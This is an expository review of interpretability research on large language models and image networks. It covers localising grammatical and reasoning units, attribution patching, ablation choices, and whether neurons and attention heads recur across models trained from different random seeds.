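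A possible explanation is that a contrast cancels whatever its two conditions share. A unit that the model needs for adding any two numbers might respond equally to 151 + 192 and 7 + 15. Its t-value would then be close to zero, so the localiser would not select it. Jamaa and colleagues recommend broader sets of stimuli, including multiplication, logic puzzles and memory tasks. The result for the language localiser is much stronger than the others, but it has not yet been tested against the low-activation control.

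### One grammatical rule at a time

A localiser can also target something much narrower than language as a whole. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for units that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". They searched separately for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English, using 1,000 sentence pairs per phenomenon, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

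The researchers first checked whether two maps of the same model agree. For each phenomenon, they divided the sentence pairs into two halves, ran the localiser on each half, and counted how many of the top 1% of units appeared in both maps. The average overlap across models was between 63% and 95%, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the "ungrammatical" sentences were really grammatical ones, the overlap was also about 1%. The maps therefore depend far more on the grammatical contrast than on the particular sentences. For sets of equal size, this overlap is the same as the Dice coefficient, so it can be compared with Dice scores for repeated language maps of one person. The model maps repeat about as well or better.

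To test whether the models rely on these units, the researchers set each phenomenon's units to zero and measured accuracy on held-out sentence pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 when they zeroed random units. The loss varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B, 12.7 in Mistral-7B and only 0.8 in DeepSeek-7B, while the other four models lost between 3.9 and 5.5. The phenomena with the most repeatable maps did not show the largest losses. A localiser can therefore find the same units every time even if the model doesn't rely on them, and a researcher who has confirmed the units' importance in Gemma can't assume it in DeepSeek.

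The relations between phenomena look more general. Agreement is the grammatical requirement that two words match, such as a verb and its subject ("she runs"), a determiner and its noun ("these dogs"), or a reflexive pronoun and the noun it refers to ("Katherine helped herself"). Units for one of these three kinds overlapped with units for the other two by 15% to 23% on average, but with units for phenomena other than agreement by only 6% to 8%. Phenomena within linguists' other categories overlapped less. Those grouped under quantifiers, for example, shared hardly any units, although each had a repeatable set of units. The pattern for agreement also appeared in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, the more alike two languages were in structure, the more units they shared for subject-verb agreement.

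### Attribution patching

A localiser selects units by how they respond, and researchers find out only afterwards whether those units affect the output. Activation patching measures the effect directly but needs a separate model run for each component. Qwen2.5-72B has about 2.4 million neurons in its feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, so testing them all on a single sentence pair would take that many runs.

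Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a shortcut called attribution patching. It starts with two inputs that differ in one respect and have different correct continuations. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". The researchers run the model on both inputs and record each neuron's activation z. They also calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes when that neuron's activation changes slightly. Each neuron's score is

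score = (z_original − z_alternative) × gradient

If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.4, its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. This score estimates how much the preference for "are" would shrink if the neuron received its "key" value instead. A second neuron might distinguish the two nouns more sharply, with activations of 3.0 and 0, but have a gradient of zero. Its score is zero because the model doesn't use this information in a way that affects the verb. The method favours neurons that both carry the relevant information and influence the answer, and it scores every neuron with a few calculations.

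The score is only an estimate, based on the assumption that the effect grows in proportion to the change in activation. It is too high for a neuron whose influence levels off after a small change. Han and colleagues therefore also tested the top-scoring neurons with real interventions.

Individual feed-forward neurons are also easier to justify as units to map than single coordinates of the residual stream. A non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, whereas the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, so a single coordinate there may not be a natural part of the model.

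### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues applied the method to 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. A physical task might be to judge whether a rubber duck floats, and a social one to judge how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models came from four families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

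Two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, and two tasks from different domains had 3.0%. The gap held in every model and every domain. Both figures are far above the 0.05% or so expected from two random selections of 0.1% of neurons, but neither is high in absolute terms. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 23% of their selected neurons, so even within a domain, most of a task's top neurons differ from those of another task. The domains also seem to be less separate further down the ranking. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times that across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%.

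To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and changed their activations while the model did a second task. Each neuron was given the activation it would have had on the alternative version of the second task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different ones. (Averaging the six models' own results gives 23.5 and 2.7.) The loss within a domain was largest for formal reasoning, at 32.0 points, and smallest for social reasoning, at 7.9 points. The social reasoning loss was not significantly different from the 2.0-point loss for other domains. Theory of mind was also one of the abilities that the localisers had failed to locate.

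### Comparing models without matching neurons

Han and colleagues compared the pattern of overlaps across models rather than individual neurons, because neuron 500 of a Llama layer, for example, has no counterpart in a Qwen layer. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree.

Take two pairs of tasks: addition with multiplication, and addition with predicting whether things float. In each model, one of the pairs shares more neurons than the other, and two models either agree or disagree about which it is. Repeating this for every possible combination gives

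τ = (agreements − disagreements) / (number of comparisons)

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The average tau between pairs of the six models was 0.70, so two models agreed in about 85% of comparisons on average, ignoring ties. For the damage caused by the interventions, the average tau was 0.59. A researcher who knows which tasks share neurons in Llama can predict fairly well which tasks share neurons in Qwen, but not which neurons they share.

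The models might agree only because their neurons track vocabulary, since all the models saw the same prompts and tasks in the same domain often use similar words. The researchers tested this and found that similar wording explains some of the pattern but not all of it. They grouped the tasks by shared neurons and by prompt similarity, then compared each grouping with the four domains on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best of four measures of textual similarity scored 0.39. After the researchers adjusted for that measure, two tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than two from different domains, though the difference was much smaller than with the other three adjustments.

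Han and colleagues also ran the procedure on GPT-2 Small, which can handle the language tasks but very few of the others. They found the broad division between language and everything else, but not the finer divisions between formal, physical and social reasoning. They conclude that the finer divisions come from the computations a model performs and not from the test materials. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single model that is hundreds of times smaller and years older than the others. On reasoning tasks it usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a question, so there was little correct behaviour for attribution patching to explain. The comparison is a reasonable check on the method, but it doesn't show at what size or level of skill the finer divisions appear.

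### Damage from setting a unit to zero

The simplest way to ablate a unit is to set its activation to zero, as Jamaa and colleagues and Kryvosheieva and colleagues did. Han and colleagues object that a unit may never take that value in normal use. If a unit's activation always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, for example, the parts of the model that use it have only ever received values near 5, so a zero can disrupt them no matter what the unit does. Comparing with random units doesn't fully solve this, because the selected units may have unusually large activations, so setting them to zero would disrupt the model more.

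Replacing the activation with its average is gentler, but Han and colleagues warn that this too can put the model in a state it would never reach on its own. They prefer to insert the value from the alternative input. The neuron really takes these values, but they also push the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues compared the three methods in Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks in the neurons' own domain and then on tasks in the other domains.

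| Neurons for | Value from alternative input | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Losses are always larger within a domain than across domains, so the division into domains doesn't depend on the ablation method, but the size of the loss clearly does. Most of the 25.9 points in the main experiment probably come from misleading the model, and removing the same neurons would cause a much smaller loss. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also repeated their experiment with average values, and the units they had selected still mattered more than random ones. The objection is therefore more a reason to distrust the size of an effect, or a comparison between studies that ablate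 differently, than to dismiss the effects altogether.

The table also bears on whether language is separable from reasoning. Inserting values from the alternative input is a weak test of this, because the neurons that read "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" have nearly the same activations for both, so swapping the values barely disturbs them. Setting the activations to zero does disturb them, yet it lowered performance in the other domains by only 0.7 points. When the researchers set the top 5% of language neurons to zero in the same model and asked about an ageing rubber band, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right.

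This resembles the separation that AlKhamissi and colleagues could not find, but the two teams selected units by very different criteria. The contrast between sentences and non-words picks out units that respond to language in general, while most of Han and colleagues' language tasks concern details such as whether a noun is singular. A model can presumably answer physics questions without the neurons that choose between "is" and "are", but not without the units it needs to read the questions.

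### English neurons and Chinese neurons

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited several claimed parallels between language models and brains, using 17 models from five families with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To test one of these parallels, the separation of languages, they looked for neurons that matter more for Chinese than for English and vice versa, set them to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language.

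If damage to a model's Chinese neurons hurts Chinese more than English, Chinese might simply be more fragile. The case for separate neurons is much stronger if damage to English neurons also hurts English more than Chinese. Neuropsychologists look for this two-way pattern, called a double dissociation. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more in all 17 models, but only five showed the full double dissociation, with English also hurt significantly more when the English neurons were ablated.

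Wu and colleagues report another result that better supports the idea of separate neurons. When they added the Chinese and English effects together, the sum was significantly positive in every model. If Chinese is more fragile in general, that inflates the Chinese effect and shrinks the English effect by the same amount, so it cancels out of the sum. The models therefore do seem to have some neurons that matter more for one language than for the other. The tests used only 12 held-out sentences per language, so some of the missing English effects may have been too small to detect.

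The outcome also depended on how the researchers defined importance, enough to change the conclusion about English. In the main analysis, they ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much each neuron affects the model's predictions. They then ranked neurons by how much more active each was for one language than for the other, which is close to what a localiser does. In the nine models where they tried both methods, the second ranking gave a significant effect for Chinese in seven and for English in seven. Wu and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, but since the counts are equal, the asymmetry seems to have disappeared instead.

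The selection rule also affected which number-responsive neurons the researchers found. When they selected neurons by linear correlation with a number's size, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number grows. When they used a rule that allowed for curves, they also found neurons that respond most to a particular number, as some animal neurons do. Neurons of this second type made up 43% of the 30 best-tuned neurons in Llama-3.1-70B and none in several Qwen models. Some of the variation between published claims must therefore come from the selection rule, but model families also differ under the same rule.

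By contrast, a claim that required no selection of neurons held in all 17 models. Wu and colleagues could train a probe to read a city's latitude and longitude from each model's residual stream. However, they trained a new probe for each model and did not test whether the models use this information.

### Every model mapped from scratch

In all of these studies, the researchers mapped each model separately. They tested whether a function can be localised in each model and whether functions are related to one another in the same way across models. None of them took the list of units found in one model, ablated the units with the same numbers in another, and compared the damage with that from ablating the second model's own list. The experiment would not make sense for most pairs of these models, because their layers differ in number and size. GPT2-XL, for example, has 48 layers of 1,600 units,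 while Mistral-7B has 32 layers of 4,096.

These researchers came closest to a claim about position in their findings on depth. Averaging over their six models, Han and colleagues found that neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the middle and later layers, and that only language neurons were also common in the early ones. Wu and colleagues found that adding a concept's direction to the residual stream worked best about 80% of the way through the layers in all five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This result is rough because they compared only three positions in that analysis, of which this was the deepest. Researchers can use findings like these to decide which part of a new model to search first, much as they use parcels in the brain.

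None of the studies included models that differ only in their random seed. The difference between the losses in Gemma-3-4B and DeepSeek-7B could therefore come from their architecture, training data, size or starting weights. Gemma-3-4B retrained from another seed might also show a loss different from both.

Repeating the language localiser on a new model takes only 480 short inputs. Most of the work is in the ablations and controls that test whether the map means anything in that model, and the results of Jamaa and colleagues are a good reason to run them.

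## Single neurons in networks trained from different seeds

To isolate the effect of the seed, researchers compare models that differ only in their seed and check whether the neurons of one have counterparts in another. They match neurons by their responses to the same inputs, much as hyperalignment matches activity across brains. A neuron's index can't be used for matching, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes.

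### Matching neurons by correlation

The researchers run both networks on the same inputs and record every neuron's activations. For a neuron a in network A and a neuron b in network B, they then calculate the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²)

Here ā and b̄ are the two neurons' average activations, and each sum runs over the inputs. Suppose a has activations 0, 0, 2 and 2 on four inputs, and b has 1, 1, 3 and 7. The averages are 1 and 3, so the differences from the average are −1, −1, 1, 1 for a and −2, −2, 0, 4 for b. The products of the paired differences add up to 8, and the squared differences add up to 4 for a and 24 for b, so r = 8/√(4 × 24), or about 0.82. Multiplying all of b's activations by ten would not change r, which is useful because the strength of a neuron's response is partly arbitrary.

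Repeating this for every pair of neurons gives a table. Here is an invented one for two networks with four neurons each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| A4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The simplest rule pairs each neuron in A with the neuron in B that has the highest correlation in its row. A1 pairs with B2, while A2 and A3 both pair with B1, so the matching is many-to-one. A4's best match is B3, with a correlation of only 0.30. If the researchers require a correlation of at least 0.5, A4 has no counterpart in B.

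One-to-one matching uses each neuron in B only once and picks the set of pairs with the highest total. Here that total is 0.92 + 0.90 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 2.37, with A2 paired with B1 and A3 with B4. B1 responds to much the same inputs as both A2 and A3, but because it can be paired with only one of them, A3 now looks as if it has no counterpart either.

### Image networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues tried both rules on four image classifiers with the same slightly modified AlexNet architecture but different starting weights. The networks' accuracy ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. They compared each neuron only with neurons in the same layer of another network. Between two of the networks, 17% of neurons in the first layer had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The figure was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Replacing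 correlation with mutual information, which also captures non-linear relationships, made little difference, as seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues offered as evidence for universality also come from an early layer. In InceptionV1, they had much better evidence than a correlation that these neurons detect curves. The neurons responded to synthetic curves at the expected angle but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. As the researchers rotated an image, one neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. But they were looking for a kind of neuron they already knew, so they didn't measure what share of a network's neurons recur.

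Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, compared image networks without matching neurons. They trained ten versions of each architecture, showed them 1,000 images, and measured how differently each layer responded to every pair of images, which gave 499,500 distances per layer. Two networks that group and separate the images in the same way have the same pattern of distances, even if their neurons are in a different order.

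The distances matched closely in the first layers, but by the last layer of one small architecture, two networks shared only 44% of the variance in their distances on average. The lowest figure was 71% in a second small architecture and 62% in AlexNet. Changing the seed made about as much difference as training on a separate set of images from the same categories. Most of the mismatch was in the distances between individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses within each of the ten categories and compared the distances between categories, the shared variance in the first architecture rose from 44% to 88%. They recommend that neuroscientists treat networks like experimental participants and study them in groups.

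### Five versions of GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, counted neurons that recur across models trained from different seeds. They used five seeds each of GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M, and recorded activations on 100 million tokens of text. Because a neuron's counterpart could be in any layer, they compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in another. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons in its feed-forward blocks, so comparing two versions of it means calculating nearly ten billion correlations.

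With so many candidates, the best correlation will be well above zero even for a neuron without a true counterpart. The researchers therefore needed a baseline. They replaced the neurons in each layer of the second model with random mixtures of those neurons, which carry roughly the same information but correspond to no real neuron. They then calculated each neuron's excess correlation:

excess = average over the other four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

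A neuron whose best correlations average 0.84, with a baseline of 0.24, has an excess of 0.60. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and admitted that no principled threshold exists. This test is stricter than the one Li and colleagues used. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.70 and a baseline of 0.30 would pass theirs but fail this one, so the shares of neurons that passed in the two studies are not comparable.

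Gurnee and colleagues report that 1–5% of neurons have close counterparts in models trained from different seeds. The share was 1.23% in GPT-2 Medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. (The count they give for GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 neurons, is actually 1.27%.) A researcher who has described one of the remaining neurons in GPT-2 Medium, nearly 99% of the total, therefore can't expect to find a close counterpart after retraining from another seed.

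The few neurons that recur tend to recur in all the models compared. Each universal neuron in GPT-2 Medium has a best match in each of the other four models, and the highest and lowest of those four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average. A neuron's best match also tended to be at a similar depth, so a researcher would know roughly where to look.

The researchers suggest that the share may fall as models get larger. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the share is more than three times as high in GPT-2 Small as in Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and neurons. The two models differ in their training text and in several details of architecture and training.

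### What the universal neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of the universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests to sort them into families. Layer numbers in this table start at 0.

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | Layers 0 and 1 |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, for example one that contains a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
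| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Plurals, negation or verb forms | No particular layers |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada | No pattern reported |

Some unigram neurons respond most to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters. Universal neurons fire less often than others in their layer but occasionally very strongly, as one would expect of neurons that each respond to one thing. Many are near-duplicates, including 105 for the token that marks the beginning of a text, so the models share fewer distinct features than universal neurons.

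They also looked at neurons' outgoing weights, which determine how a neuron affects the rest of the network. In all five versions of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that make a related set of tokens, such as years, more likely become increasingly common after about the middle layer. In the final layers, neurons that make such a set less likely outnumber them. Comparing the number of each kind at each depth across seeds did not require matching individual neurons.

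The researchers intervened on some neurons to test what they do. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had large outgoing weights but hardly any direct effect on which tokens the model predicted, so they suspected that it controls how confident the predictions are. They fixed its activation at increasingly high values and, for comparison, did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising the neuron's activation made the model's predictions much less certain but barely changed the rank of the correct token. A neuron in the layer before had the opposite effect, and GPT-2 Small had a similar pair.

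In another test, they removed one neuron's contribution to the input of a single attention head. The head then attended less to the beginning of the text, where heads often attend when they have little to contribute, and its output became stronger. The neuron therefore seems to help switch the head off.

These interventions are good evidence about the neurons tested, but the researchers report them for only one seed of each model. Two highly correlated neurons respond to the same inputs, but they may not have the same effect on the output. To show that a neuron's function recurs, researchers would have to repeat the intervention on its counterparts in the other four models.

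### Later counts

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the count on five seeds of GPT-2 Small, using 5 million tokens and three points in training. At the last point, three-quarters of the way through training, 5.7% of neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6, so it depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. The 5.7% is also not quite comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues counted universal neurons separately for each pair of models instead of averaging each neuron's score over four models.

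They found that neurons that were universal at one point in training were usually still universal at the next. They also report that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero, about 94% of its feed-forward neurons, changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe, and the experiment needs repeating with a control group the same size as the universal group.

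At the 0.5 threshold, the two studies found that recurring neurons made up between about 1.2% and 5.7% of the total in models with 160 to 410 million parameters. Neither team counted recurring neurons in larger models, so their figures don't show whether the share falls with size.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, looked at which neurons have counterparts in models with different architectures. They automatically scored how interpretable each neuron's responses are and measured the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model. More interpretable neurons had better matches in all twelve comparisons among four vision models, but the relationship was weaker among three small language models (GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama). This fits the finding that universal neurons usually have clear interpretations, and suggests that the tendency isn't limited to models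 that differ only in their seed.

### Different features, or the same features spread differently

A low share of matching neurons could mean that the networks learned different things, or that they learned the same things but spread them differently over their neurons. Suppose one network has a neuron for "animal" and a neuron for "plural", while in the other, one neuron adds these two signals and another subtracts one from the other. If the signals are uncorrelated and equally strong, each neuron's best correlation with a neuron in the other network is 1/√2, or about 0.71. With 16 signals mixed equally over 16 neurons, it falls to 1/√16, or 0.25, and no neuron passes a threshold of 0.5. The two networks still carry the same information, because weighted sums of one network's neurons reproduce the other's exactly.

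Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and cat legs, but also to the fronts of cars. They suspect that networks spread features over many neurons to represent more features than they have neurons. If a neuron in a network trained from another seed combined cat faces with something other than cars, the two neurons would correlate poorly even though both networks can detect cat faces.

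A theoretical argument also supports this explanation. Zhou and Klindt consider an idealised classifier whose inputs depend on a set of hidden variables. They prove that if the network has enough neurons and training finds the best possible solution, the part of its activity that affects the answer is a linear mixture of those variables. Two such networks trained on the same task would differ only in how they mix the variables. Each neuron represents exactly one variable only under further conditions, including that the network has exactly as many neurons as there are variables and that activations are never negative. With too few neurons, the best solution is generally no longer a linear mixture, so the argument doesn't apply to networks with more features than neurons.

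The most direct test is to predict each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of several neurons in the other, which Li and colleagues did for their image networks. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons was enough for a fairly good prediction, and in the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons did nearly as well as all of them. In the third to fifth layers, predictions were poor even using every neuron. The researchers could not tell whether the networks had learned different features there or the fitting procedure had failed.

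The distances that Mehrer and colleagues measured suggest that deeper layers really do differ between networks. Rotating a layer's axes, which is one way to spread the same features differently across neurons, leaves most such distances almost unchanged, so it can't explain a drop to 44%. But distances do change if two networks represent the same feature with different strengths, so some of the drop may come from features that both networks have.

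Counts of matching neurons in GPT-2 can't show whether networks trained from different seeds learn different features or spread the same features across neurons differently. Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of matches as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does, which is reasonable under either explanation. To decide between the two, researchers would have to try to predict the activity of neurons without a counterpart from combinations of neurons in another seed, on text not used for fitting. They would also need to try this with an untrained network, because a weighted sum of thousands of neurons can predict a good deal by chance. If the predictions worked only for the trained network, researchers would then change the combination's activity and check whether the output changes as it does for the original neuron. If it does,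 the two networks share a feature that they spread differently. If it doesn't, the second network carries the information but doesn't use it in the same way. A failed prediction would point to different features, provided the researchers had also tried neurons from other layers and non-linear combinations.

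## Attention heads in retrained language models

Attention heads are easier than neurons to compare across seeds. A neuron gives one number per token on an arbitrary scale, while a head gives a table of proportions whose rows and columns are the tokens of the text. Here is an invented table, known as an attention pattern, for one head and the text "the lazy fox slept":

| | the | lazy | fox | slept |
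|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | | | |
| lazy | 0.90 | 0.10 | | |
| fox | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | |
| slept | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Each row shows how the head divides its attention when the model processes one token. The weights in a row add up to 1 and cover only that token and earlier ones, because these models read from left to right. At "fox", the head gives 85% of its attention to "lazy", so most of what it adds to the residual stream there normally comes from "lazy".

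To produce its table of attention weights, a head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that token gets. Models from different seeds may use different axes for these vectors, but the table depends only on how well queries and keys match. Researchers can therefore compare tables from two seeds cell by cell without first aligning the models' activations, as long as both models split the text into the same tokens. They still have to decide which heads to compare.

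### Previous-token heads in 36 models

The head in the table mostly attends to the token just before the current one. Trott measured this tendency with the score

R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(i,j) is the attention from token i to token j, and n is the number of tokens. The head above scores (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80)/3, or 0.85. Trott used sentences from ten English stories to score every head in nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. He scored them at 16 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training.

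In all four sizes, the highest score in the model rose sharply near step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. Larger models rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher scores. Trott correlated the models' highest scores across checkpoints. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

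These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low, jump once and level off will correlate strongly. Trott also had no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so he could not see small differences in timing. But the jump came very early in training in models of every size, and he found the same timing with each of the ten stories.

Location was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they tended somewhat to be in the middle layers. When Trott also tried dividing a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, his results on location changed but those on timing did not.

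Trott stresses that he measured where heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. A head can attend to the previous token without passing on anything that later layers use. To show that these heads have the same function in every seed, he would have had to ablate them in each one and compare how much the model's predictions worsened.

### Which kind of lamb

*Start Making Sense(s)*, which Trott wrote with Pamela Rivière, includes such ablations, but only for the standard releases of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. Rivière and Trott studied how the models resolve ambiguous nouns. "Lamb" is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so a model that resolves the word should represent it differently in the two phrases. They measured the distance between the two representations for many such pairs and tested how well it predicted people's ratings of how related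 the meanings were. At the end of training, the distances explained 15% of the variance in the ratings for Pythia-14M and 52% for Pythia-410M.

In Pythia-14M, heads 1 and 2 of layer 3 attended strongly from the noun to the adjective. Setting these heads' query and key weights to zero reduced the model's disambiguation performance more than doing the same to two other heads in the layer. Averaged over training, the gap was about 21% of the intact model's performance. In Pythia-410M, ablating the six most promising heads had a tiny effect, perhaps because the model has 16 times as many heads and others perform the same function.

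The two heads in Pythia-14M behaved differently. When the researchers changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", while head 2 switched to "of". Head 2 therefore behaves like a previous-token head, which is useful here because an English adjective usually comes just before its noun. This difference could not show up in the original sentences, where the adjective was always the previous token.

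Rivière and Trott then examined nine other seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 available checkpoints. In every seed, attention to the adjective changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and disambiguation improved sharply at similar points in training. The head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. A researcher who has found this head in one seed can therefore predict quite well when its counterpart will emerge in another, but can narrow its location only to two layers.

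The heads that Rivière and Trott found in the seeds may be the previous-token heads that Trott had already counted, so this result may not be a second example of Trott's finding. Both studies used the nine released seeds of Pythia-14M, and both found the strongest heads in layers 3 and 4. For the seeds, Rivière and Trott used only the original sentences and did not run the "sort of" test or the ablations.

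### More than 1,200 training runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how closely every head in a model, whatever its type, resembles some head in the same layer of a retrained version. They used 26 configurations. Twenty-four were small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward blocks, and trained with or without weight decay. The other two were versions of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, one trained with weight decay and one without. They trained each small configuration from 50 random seeds and each GPT-2 configuration from 5, for a total of 1,210 models.

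To compare two heads, they gave both models the same text and calculated the cosine similarity of the two attention patterns:

similarity = Σ(a·b) / √(Σa² · Σb²)

Here a and b are the entries in the same cell of the two tables, and each sum runs over all the cells. The result is 1 for identical tables and would be 0 for heads that never attended to the same place. The researchers averaged this score over 100 texts, picked the best match in the same layer of the other model, and repeated this for each of the remaining seeds. A head's stability is the average score of these best matches.

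Suppose each layer has two heads, and there are three seeds, A, B and C. The similarities between A's heads and the others might be:

| | B, head 1 | B, head 2 | C, head 1 | C, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, head 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| A, head 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The best matches for A's head 1 score 0.95 and 0.85, so its stability is 0.90. Those for head 2 score 0.70 and 0.60, so its stability is 0.65. The layer's stability is the average of the two, about 0.78. In each of the other models, the same head is the best match for both of A's heads, which the method allows.

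In one model with 8 layers of 8 heads, stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Stability also dipped in other deep models. In the 8- and 12-layer configurations, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the model, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider than in shallow models. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, scores rose only slightly. Most heads still had their best match at the same depth, but middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers. This fits Trott's finding that the strongest head in Pythia-14M moved by one layer between seeds.

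Bali and colleagues also report that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers. In one model per configuration, they set each head's output to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative with depth. If this is right, the heads in later layers that researchers would most like to explain are the least likely to have a counterpart after retraining. But each correlation comes from 8 to 16 heads of a single model, so the evidence is weak.

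### Weight decay and the residual stream

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward blocks, but made little difference in the 2- and 4-layer models that had these blocks. Models trained with and without it were typically about equally good at predicting text. Two laboratories could therefore build equally capable models from the same architecture and data, but the one that used weight decay could get much more stable heads.

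Bali and colleagues suspect that weight decay helps by keeping the weights small. In all 18 configurations with at least four layers, layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.96. (They also report correlations for two-layer models, but a correlation between two points can only be 1 or −1.) The GPT-2 Small comparison isolates the effect of weight decay less well than the others, because the version with weight decay also had twice the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

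The residual stream scored higher for similarity across seeds than the heads did. The researchers measured it with centred kernel alignment, which tests whether texts with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in another. Mehrer and colleagues made a similar comparison using distances between images. The researchers suggest that the more similar residual stream explains how models with different heads can still produce similar outputs. That may well be true, but the higher score doesn't prove that the residual stream varies less, because the two scores aren't on the same scale. The score for heads compares them individually, while the score for the residual stream compares a whole vector and ignores any rotation of its axes.

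### What a best match can hide

A stability of 0.70 is an average similarity, not the share of heads that recur. Heads with nothing in common can have a high similarity on a short text. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token must agree for the first two tokens, because token 1 can only attend to itself and token 2's previous token is the first. Their similarity on a text of n tokens is therefore 2/n, which is 0.67 for three tokens and 0.04 for 50.

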